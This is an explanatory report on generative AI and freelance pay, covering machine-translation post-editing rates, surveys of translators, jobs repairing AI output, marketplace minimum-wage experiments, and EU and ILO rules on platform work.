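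Some translators keep what they gain by working faster. In the Belgian survey, 39% said they had at least occasionally used machine translation without telling the client while charging the full translation rate. The true share may be higher, because several respondents who answered "never" still used machine translation for parts of a text.

Between 2018 and 2024, agencies' average rate for translation stayed at about €0.10 a word, and the rate for direct clients fell from €0.13 to €0.12. Inflation made the real decline larger, but neither rate collapsed. These rates exclude post-editing, which counts as a separate service, so they don't show the pay translators lose when work shifts to it. For the half of respondents who offered post-editing, it made up 27% of their workload on average. If 27% of a translator's words move from translation at €0.10 to post-editing at €0.06, she earns 11%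 less per word overall, even though neither rate has changed.

Many respondents in *How Are You Feeling About 2026?* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) described agency work as "a race to the bottom". The paper quotes a British translator whose main agency had halved its post-editing rates a year earlier and was now asking for a further cut. The cuts could also reflect better machine drafts, which need fewer corrections.

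### Lost work and the people who answer surveys

In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British association, asked its members and other authors about generative AI. Of the translators who replied, 36% had already lost work to it, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that 43% said AI had reduced their income. If the same translators answered both questions, at least 7% were earning less without having lost any work, which suggests that their rates had fallen. But the survey had only 787 responses from writers, illustrators and translators combined, and the Society has 12,500 members.

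Low response rates make such percentages hard to interpret. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026), Bowker and Rodrigues invited about 2,750 members of Quebec's translators' association to take a survey in late 2025. Of the 197 who answered the relevant question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. That is 58 people, or about 2% of those invited. If worried translators were more likely to respond, the true share is lower. But anyone who had already given up translation and left the association would not have been invited.

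Bowker and Rodrigues compare their result with a British survey, *Translators' work-related quality of life survey report 2025*, in which 66% of respondents expected to stay in the profession for at least five more years. The 381 participants were members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) and answered in the summer of 2024, over a year before the Quebec survey. Although most expected to stay, only a quarter felt their pay was fair for their experience (ITI, 2026).

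Europe-wide surveys give conflicting results on rates. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, describe a 2024 survey in which freelancers reported an overall fall in prices for the first time in the survey's history. They also cite another from that year, in which roughly 70% of about 600 respondents said their rates had stayed the same or risen. Part of the difference may come from which work respondents have in mind. A translator whose rate for translation hasn't changed can truthfully call it stable while doing more and more post-editing.

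A year after the survey recorded falling prices, ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) found that almost one in four freelancers was considering giving up freelance work. It also warns that the answers reflect the general mood of the market as well as people's actual experience. In the British poll that Hebblethwaite reports, 42% were pessimistic about their work in 2026, but nearly a third were optimistic, and some translators thought clients were coming back after trying AI.

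Translators from languages that AI used to handle badly may come under pressure next. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (Aboelezz, Hebblethwaite and Worne, 2026) reports that AI has improved faster than expected in languages such as Arabic and Chinese.

### Paying someone to repair AI output

Other freelancers now get work that resembles post-editing. Job posts on Freelancer.com for correcting AI output rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. Upwork reported a 70% rise in such jobs over a year, and Fiverr said searches for "AI cleanup" had grown more than 20-fold since 2023.

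All three figures come from an article in the Guardian, which got them from the marketplaces. They can't be combined, because one counts posts, another jobs and the third searches, and they cover different periods. Freelancer.com counted posts by looking for phrases such as "AI error", so its count might include some jobs for fixing AI software.

Repair jobs are growing from a small base. Zhu and colleagues' data for 2022 to 2024 contain about 65,000 Freelancer.com posts a month. At that rate, 10,760 repair jobs over 11 months would be about 1.5% of all posts, far too few to make up for the decline in writing and design.

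Freelancers complain that clients underpay for repairs to AI-generated work. One client offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book, and expected each to take about 15 minutes. Van Linda turned the job down. At the client's estimate, it would have paid more than $130 an hour, over twice his usual rate of $65. But another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck, whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. If the book's pictures had taken two hours each, Van Linda would have earned only $17 to $19 an hour.

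The illustrator and the client disagreed more about how long the work would take than about what an hour was worth. A client who can't draw may see a nearly finished picture and assume the rest is quick. Charging by the hour would protect the illustrator from that mistake, as it protects a translator from a bad draft, but a client who expects to pay for four hours may refuse to pay for 28.

Some freelancers fix AI output because they need the money. Kiesha Richardson, a writer in the US state of Georgia, finds rewriting AI text "demoralizing", but it now makes up half of her assignments, according to Freelance Informer. Van Linda stopped taking such jobs in late 2025 and says clients disappointed with AI have since come to him for hand-drawn work.

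### Does correcting AI make freelancers less skilled?

Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that repairing AI output is a trap for freelancers. Clients let AI do the routine work and pay freelancers less to correct it than they once paid for original work. A writer who spends all day correcting AI errors gets less practice at writing, which matters because freelancers have no employer to train them and learn mainly through paid work. Clients also assume that almost anyone can check a text, so the premium for skill shrinks. As AI improves and needs less checking, the writer loses the repair work too, without having kept up the old skill or learned a new one.

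Lower pay is the best-supported part of the argument. Rajpal draws on interviews from an unfinished study and doesn't say how many freelancers took part, but the Belgian post-editing rates and the illustrators' complaints also point to lower pay. Rajpal cites research in which people paid less for AI-assisted work even when the quality was the same, because they thought it took less effort.

The claim that freelancers lose skill when they switch to checking AI's work isn't backed by measurements of what they could do before and after. The claim that AI will then take over the checking as well is a prediction. Rajpal overstates how far translation had shifted by 2024 in presenting it as a completed example. Half of the Belgian translators didn't offer post-editing, and in the ITI survey it made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average. Most of these translators were still getting plenty of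 practice at translating. Translators who did more post-editing also enjoyed it more, though they were less likely to think their pay was fair.

Rajpal acknowledges that checking can also require more expertise than producing the first draft, because a mistake in fluent text is hard to spot. The senior developers who finish clients' half-built software presumably keep up their skills by doing that work.

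The argument is more convincing for beginners, who don't yet have the skill. New designers could learn on jobs like Hossain's cheap logos, and several of the Bangladeshi freelancers thought AI was hardest on newcomers. Experienced people may also become less willing to teach. Of the 48 Quebec translators who could supervise a student placement, 23 were less willing or no longer willing to do so because of AI, while seven were more willing.

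### Freelancers who say AI helps them

Many of the Bangladeshi freelancers also described gains from AI. Mehedi Hasan Limon, who runs a small digital marketing agency, uses Gemini and ChatGPT every day and says work takes much less time than it used to. Meem Jahan, a student who builds websites, has ChatGPT write the standard parts of her code, about 40% of the total, and then edits them. Harsh Kumar, an app and web developer in India, told NBC News that demand for repairing AI's work was growing, according to Freelance Informer.

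AI can also help freelancers move into unfamiliar work. Rajpal cites a study in which freelancers used it to plan their learning and explore new skills, but didn't trust it as their main teacher because it was inconsistent and they had to check its answers. They were often learning to stay employable that month rather than to expand into a new field.

These accounts are about working faster and learning, and none of the freelancers quoted credits AI with winning a first client or making up for weak English. Marketplace records suggest such gains exist. After ChatGPT's release, non-native English speakers' earnings on Upwork rose slightly relative to native speakers'. Hasan's study probably included few freelancers who were just starting out, because participants needed at least three completed projects and more than $300 in earnings. It therefore leaves out most of the newcomers whom Hossain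 blames for the $1 logo. They might describe that price as their way into the market.

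## Bargaining power, minimum rates and collective agreements

The logo designers in Sajjad Hossain's circle once had a minimum price of $5, but they couldn't enforce it against newcomers who charged $1. A marketplace could enforce a minimum by blocking lower bids, and freelancers in some countries can negotiate one with the companies that hire them. Whether either approach would stop undercutting depends on why freelancers accept low rates and what clients do when they can no longer pay those rates.

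### Why low offers are hard to refuse

Freelancers were undercutting each other long before ChatGPT. *Digital labour and development* (Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta, 2017) draws on interviews with 125 online workers in six African and South-East Asian countries in 2014 and 2015. Nu, a software tester in Vietnam, looked up what freelancers elsewhere charged and set her own rate lower. Vi, a Vietnamese translator, thought five cents a word was fair but would accept three if he really wanted the job. Tala, a virtual assistant in the Philippines, lowered her rate from $8 an hour to $3.50 because she couldn't find work.

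The researchers mainly blame oversupply. The marketplace they studied had nine million registered workers and four million registered clients, though many of both were inactive. Workers tended to see each other as competitors, and few tried to act together. In related research from Oxford, 94% of online workers belonged to no union or workers' association, according to Oxfam's *What do we know about ‘online gig work’ in developing countries?*

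Bidding fees also make it costly to turn down a client. Suppose a proposal on Upwork takes ten Connects, or $1.50, and a translator wins one job for every 28 proposals. She spends $42 on proposals for each job she gets, plus the time it takes to write them. If a client asks for $40 off at the last moment, agreeing is cheaper than looking for another client.

A freelancer cannot easily take her reputation to another site. Jean, a transcriber in the Philippines, told Graham and colleagues that she got most of her work from other freelancers, often with more than 500 reviews, who attracted more orders than they could handle. They paid her a small fraction of what the client paid them. Freelancers with many reviews can therefore make money from other people's work.

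Freelancers may not know what their reputation depends on. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, spent over three years studying a marketplace that had introduced a secret formula for rating freelancers. Some people's scores fell after a project that seemed to have gone well, and they couldn't work out why. In a summary of the study, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology, 2021), Rahman adds that they had no way to appeal. Some who depended on the site tried to persuade clients to pay them elsewhere, which could get their accounts suspended. Others looked for work on different sites but found none with the same access to clients.

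The marketplace kept its scoring criteria secret because the old system was easy to game and nearly everyone had close to five stars. A specialist might benefit from a score that separated good freelancers from bad ones again. But if she doesn't know what lowers her score, she may be afraid to refuse extra unpaid work or argue about the price.

### Freelancers who set their own terms

Some of the people Graham and colleagues interviewed had done very well. Arvin, a former university lecturer in Manila, specialised in search engine optimisation for computer games and earned almost three times his old salary working 25 to 30 hours a week. Tran, a software developer in Ho Chi Minh City, raised his yearly income to $40,000 from at most $25,000. He also moved regular clients off the marketplace, so he no longer depended on it for all his work.

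Kim-Ly, a former bank accountant in the same city, was easier to replace. She began with data entry at $8 an hour, four times what the bank had paid. Her client cut the rate to $6, then ended the contract without warning, and she accepted $4 from the next one. She didn't feel skilled enough to ask for more, and $4 was still about twice her pay at the bank.

These are selected cases, so they can't show how common either experience is. Stanton and Thomas's older marketplace data give a broader picture. They estimate that each hour of work left the client and the freelancer better off by a combined $4.24, compared with not making the deal, and that $1.97 of this, or 46%, went to the freelancer. But only 8% of the people who applied for jobs over 30 months were ever hired. Oversupply seems to have reduced most people's chances of finding work more than it reduced the pay of those who found it.

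The freelancers who were hired had part of their bargaining power because clients lacked the patience to consider every applicant. Stanton and Thomas estimate these freelancers' markup over their costs at 28%, or at 20% if they assume that clients considered every applicant. AI could weaken freelancers' bargaining power by reading all 28 proposals for the exporter. If the markup actually fell to 20%, rates would drop by about 6%, even if AI didn't improve anyone's translations.

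### When the client sets the price

An employer has monopsony power if it can cut pay without losing many workers. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) measured this power on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where employers post small tasks at a fixed price and workers accept or decline them.

The researchers collected many task listings and used machine learning to separate the effect of pay from that of the task. Roughly, they tested whether tasks attracted workers faster when they paid more than their descriptions would predict. They then reanalysed five experiments in which employers had varied pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning an employer who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of its workers.

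In Fukui and colleagues' wage formula, an elasticity that low would give workers one-eleventh of the amount that firms and workers share, instead of the four-fifths in the earlier example. Employers may not use all their power over pay, but they clearly have a lot of it, even on a site where workers can switch tasks with a click.

A legal translator probably has a stronger bargaining position than a worker on Mechanical Turk. Some Mechanical Turk tasks take less than a minute and pay as little as one cent, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so comparing offers is hardly worth the time. On the marketplace that Stanton and Thomas studied, freelancers named their own price, and an average hire led to about 71 hours of paid work. Stanton and Thomas also cite an estimate that freelancers on such marketplaces outnumber workers on sites for tiny tasks and contests by more than six to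 one.

The results from Mechanical Turk are more relevant when the client sets the rate and can easily replace the worker, as in Kim-Ly's data entry work. Translation agencies that offer a set rate for post-editing are an intermediate case, because the translator can't bid but the agency may still need someone who knows the subject.

### A randomised minimum wage

*Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton, 2017) reports an experiment on a large marketplace that had no minimum wage at the time. The site randomly assigned 159,656 hourly job posts to four groups. About three-quarters had no minimum, and the rest had a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. If a freelancer bid below the minimum, the site told them to raise the bid but didn't say by how much. Neither clients nor freelancers knew about the experiment.

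These minimums were low for programmers but high for administrative work such as data entry, where half of those hired without a minimum earned less than about $4. The effects were much larger there:

| Minimum per hour | Hourly pay, all jobs | Hourly pay, administrative jobs | Hours worked, administrative jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Up almost 10% | Up 15% | Down more than 15% |
| $3 | Up almost 10% | Up 25% | Down about 20% |
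| $4 | Up 15% | Up almost 40% | Down about 20% |

The $4 minimum reduced the share of job posts that led to a hire by about two percentage points, from 35% without a minimum. Among jobs that Horton expected to pay no more than $5 an hour, the share fell by about four points, from 38%.

In administrative jobs with a $4 minimum, clients also hired freelancers who had earned about 15% more per hour in the past than those hired without a minimum. More productive people finish sooner, and Horton calculates that this could explain about half of the fall in hours. Clients may also have asked for less work. Freelancers earned more relative to the rates on their own profiles, so some of the rise in pay went to people who would have worked for less. Total earnings did not clearly rise, because hours fell as hourly pay rose.

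After the experiment, the marketplace introduced a $3 minimum for all hourly jobs. Horton compared the weeks before and after with the same weeks a year earlier. Hourly pay rose by 10% to 15%, hours fell by about 6%, and clients again shifted towards workers with higher past hourly earnings. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because other things could have changed at the same time, but it includes the effects of every client facing the minimum at once.

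The share of posts that led to a hire did not fall, but that figure leaves out clients who stopped posting. In the published version, Horton (2025) reports a large drop in posts for jobs that would probably have paid less than the minimum. An experiment on existing posts can't detect such a drop, so the small effect it found on hiring understates how much a permanent minimum would reduce hiring.

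### How a minimum could help specialists

According to Horton, clients care about the cost of the finished job, which depends on the hourly rate and how long the freelancer takes. A minimum rate raises the price of slower, cheaper workers but not that of faster, more expensive ones. It therefore narrows the price gap that undercutting widens, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to specialists.

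AI could weaken the effect by reducing the difference in speed. In these invented figures, the legal translator charges $45 an hour, the generalist charges $25, and their translations are equally good:

| | Specialist | Generalist at $25 | Generalist with a $30 minimum | Minimum needed to make the specialist cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 hours, $450 | 16 hours, $400 | 16 hours, $480 | Just over $28 |
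| With AI | 8 hours, $360 | 9 hours, $225 | 9 hours, $270 | Just over $40 |

Before AI, a $30 minimum moves the job from the generalist to the specialist. The client pays $45 an hour instead of $25 and buys ten hours instead of 16, the same pattern Horton found. With AI, the generalist is nearly as fast, so the minimum helps the specialist only if it is close to her rate.

A minimum that high would raise the lowest price for the job from $225 to $360, and the client can now use a chatbot instead. When Horton ran the experiment, surveys suggested that few clients saw local hiring as a substitute for hiring online. Horton also found no sign that clients facing the $4 minimum had moved their jobs to a competing marketplace. That result is a poor guide to how clients would react now for work that AI can do.

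Another problem is that an hourly minimum doesn't apply to fixed-price jobs. If the generalist finishes a $250 translation in nine hours, she earns almost $28 an hour. If a better AI cuts that to five hours, she earns $50 an hour, more than the specialist's hourly rate, while still charging less for the whole job. A minimum per word or per project would be harder to avoid, but whoever set it would need separate minimums for easy and difficult texts.

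A minimum also helps the specialist much less if clients can't tell from the proposals that she is better.

### Who would lose from a minimum?

A minimum rate may price out freelancers who are poorer than the specialists it protects. Among the low-paid jobs in Horton's experiment, the $4 minimum raised Americans' share of hires from about 7% to 10% and reduced Bangladeshis' share from 21% to about 18%. Lower minimums had no clear effect on where the hired freelancers lived.

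When the $3 minimum took effect across the marketplace, people who had been bidding between $2 and $3 became less than half as likely to win each job they applied for. Horton found no sign that, in the first two weeks, they gave up or sent more applications to compensate. Freelancers who already charged somewhat more than the minimum may have won more work, but they didn't raise their rates, and there was no general rise in rates.

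The evidence on newcomers is less clear. In the appendix to the published version, Horton reports no strong evidence that the experimental minimums made clients less likely to hire people without experience on the site. But about 92% of those hired without a minimum already had experience, so even a serious loss for newcomers would hardly change the overall figure. A minimum also prevents newcomers from making low first bids, which helped them win replies in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

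A marketplace could exempt a freelancer's first few jobs from its minimum rate, and Pallais's results suggest that even one job with a review can be enough. Protecting freelancers in poorer countries would be harder. A lower minimum for them would keep them in the market but also let them keep undercutting specialists elsewhere. Kim-Ly's $4 an hour was good pay in Ho Chi Minh City but would have been illegally low for an employee in the United States.

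Stanton and Thomas give a more general argument against raising clients' costs. They simulated a 10% tax on hiring, similar to American employers' payroll tax. Clients hired about a quarter less often on the jobs they posted, and experienced clients also posted 67% fewer jobs. The total benefit to workers fell by 59%. Even when the tax money went back to the workers, they were 37% worse off.

A tax may do more harm than a minimum wage, because it raises the price of every freelancer, so clients can't avoid it by switching. But the $7 minimum wage that Stanton and Thomas also simulated left both sides worse off in nearly every version. Total gains rose slightly only when clients could switch to more productive workers and past prices didn't discourage them from posting more jobs. Horton's experiment supports the first condition, but the drop in low-paid posts is evidence against the second.

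The size of the simulated effects depends heavily on that second condition. If higher past prices don't put clients off, the tax leaves workers about 12% better off once they get the money back. The data predate ChatGPT, and chatbots probably make clients more willing to leave, which strengthens the case against a high minimum for work AI can do alone. A minimum carries less risk in work where the client still needs a person, such as checking a liability clause.

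### Competition law and collective agreements

EU competition law can prevent freelancers from agreeing on a minimum rate among themselves. It treats a self-employed person as a business, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits businesses from fixing prices together. Two freelance translators who agree never to charge less than €0.10 a word could therefore be breaking the law.

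In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Dutch collective agreement that set minimum fees for self-employed musicians who filled in for members of an orchestra. The court held that it could be exempt from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements only if the musicians were "false self-employed", meaning their situation was comparable to that of employees.

The European Commission's guidelines of September 2022 apply this idea to people who work alone. They treat three groups as comparable to employees, and so free to negotiate collectively over working conditions, including pay:

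- people who earn at least half of their work income from one client
- people who do the same tasks side by side with the client's employees
- people who work through a digital labour platform, which is a company that organises individuals' work through a website or app

The Commission also says it won't take action against other solo freelancers who negotiate with a much stronger company, such as one with at least ten staff or a yearly turnover above €2 million.

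A translator who gets most of her income from one agency could therefore join others in negotiating its post-editing rate. She might not be able to do the same with a small exporter, which buys one translation and may have fewer than ten staff. The guidelines cover agreements that freelancers reach with the people or companies that hire them, so they would probably not protect designers in the EU who simply agreed among themselves not to sell a logo for less than €5. The guidelines also do not bind the courts.

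In the United States, independent contractors who agree on what to charge generally risk prosecution or lawsuits for price-fixing. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. But in 2022 a federal appeals court held that the antitrust exemption for labour disputes could cover jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race for the pay on offer, even if they were independent contractors. The ruling helps freelancers who sell only their own labour, but it binds only the federal courts in that region.

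### The EU's Platform Work Directive

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) into national law. It covers companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work can be done entirely online.

The directive's introductory text excludes sites that only advertise services or list the people who offer them. Upwork also ranks freelancers, logs their hours and handles their pay, so it probably falls under the directive. Upwork's best counterargument is that clients and freelancers choose each other and agree on the price, so it doesn't organise the work itself.

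The best-known part of the directive is a presumption of employment, which applies when the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work. The platform then has to prove that the person isn't an employee. Most Upwork freelancers would have trouble showing such control because they choose their own clients, prices and hours, so they would remain self-employed, with no right to a minimum wage.

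Other parts of the directive protect the self-employed too, and could matter more on a freelance marketplace. Platforms must explain what factors their automated systems use and give reasons for decisions such as suspending an account. Freelancers can ask for a human to review important decisions. They also have a right to take their data with them, including ratings and reviews, which would make it easier to leave a marketplace if the next one or its clients took the imported ratings seriously.

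None of these rights sets a price, and they apply only to work performed in the EU. A translator in Berlin could use them against an American marketplace, but a designer in Dhaka couldn't, even if all her clients were German.

### The International Labour Organization's treaty

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards, adopted the Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy. *Historic victory for platform workers*, a statement by the ITF, a federation of transport unions, calls it the first binding international labour standard for platform work. *Gig workers win landmark global labour protections in ILO treaty* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the convention sets definitions and protections.

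*Global aftale skal sikre millioner i digitale job* (B.T., 2026), a Danish news report, notes that countries still have to turn the agreement into national law. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so this one could not have taken effect by December 2026.

Ratification may also do less for freelancers than for delivery riders, who work in the same country as their customers. Graham and colleagues note that it is often unclear whose rules apply when online work crosses a border. In Stanton and Thomas's data, 89% of transactions crossed one.
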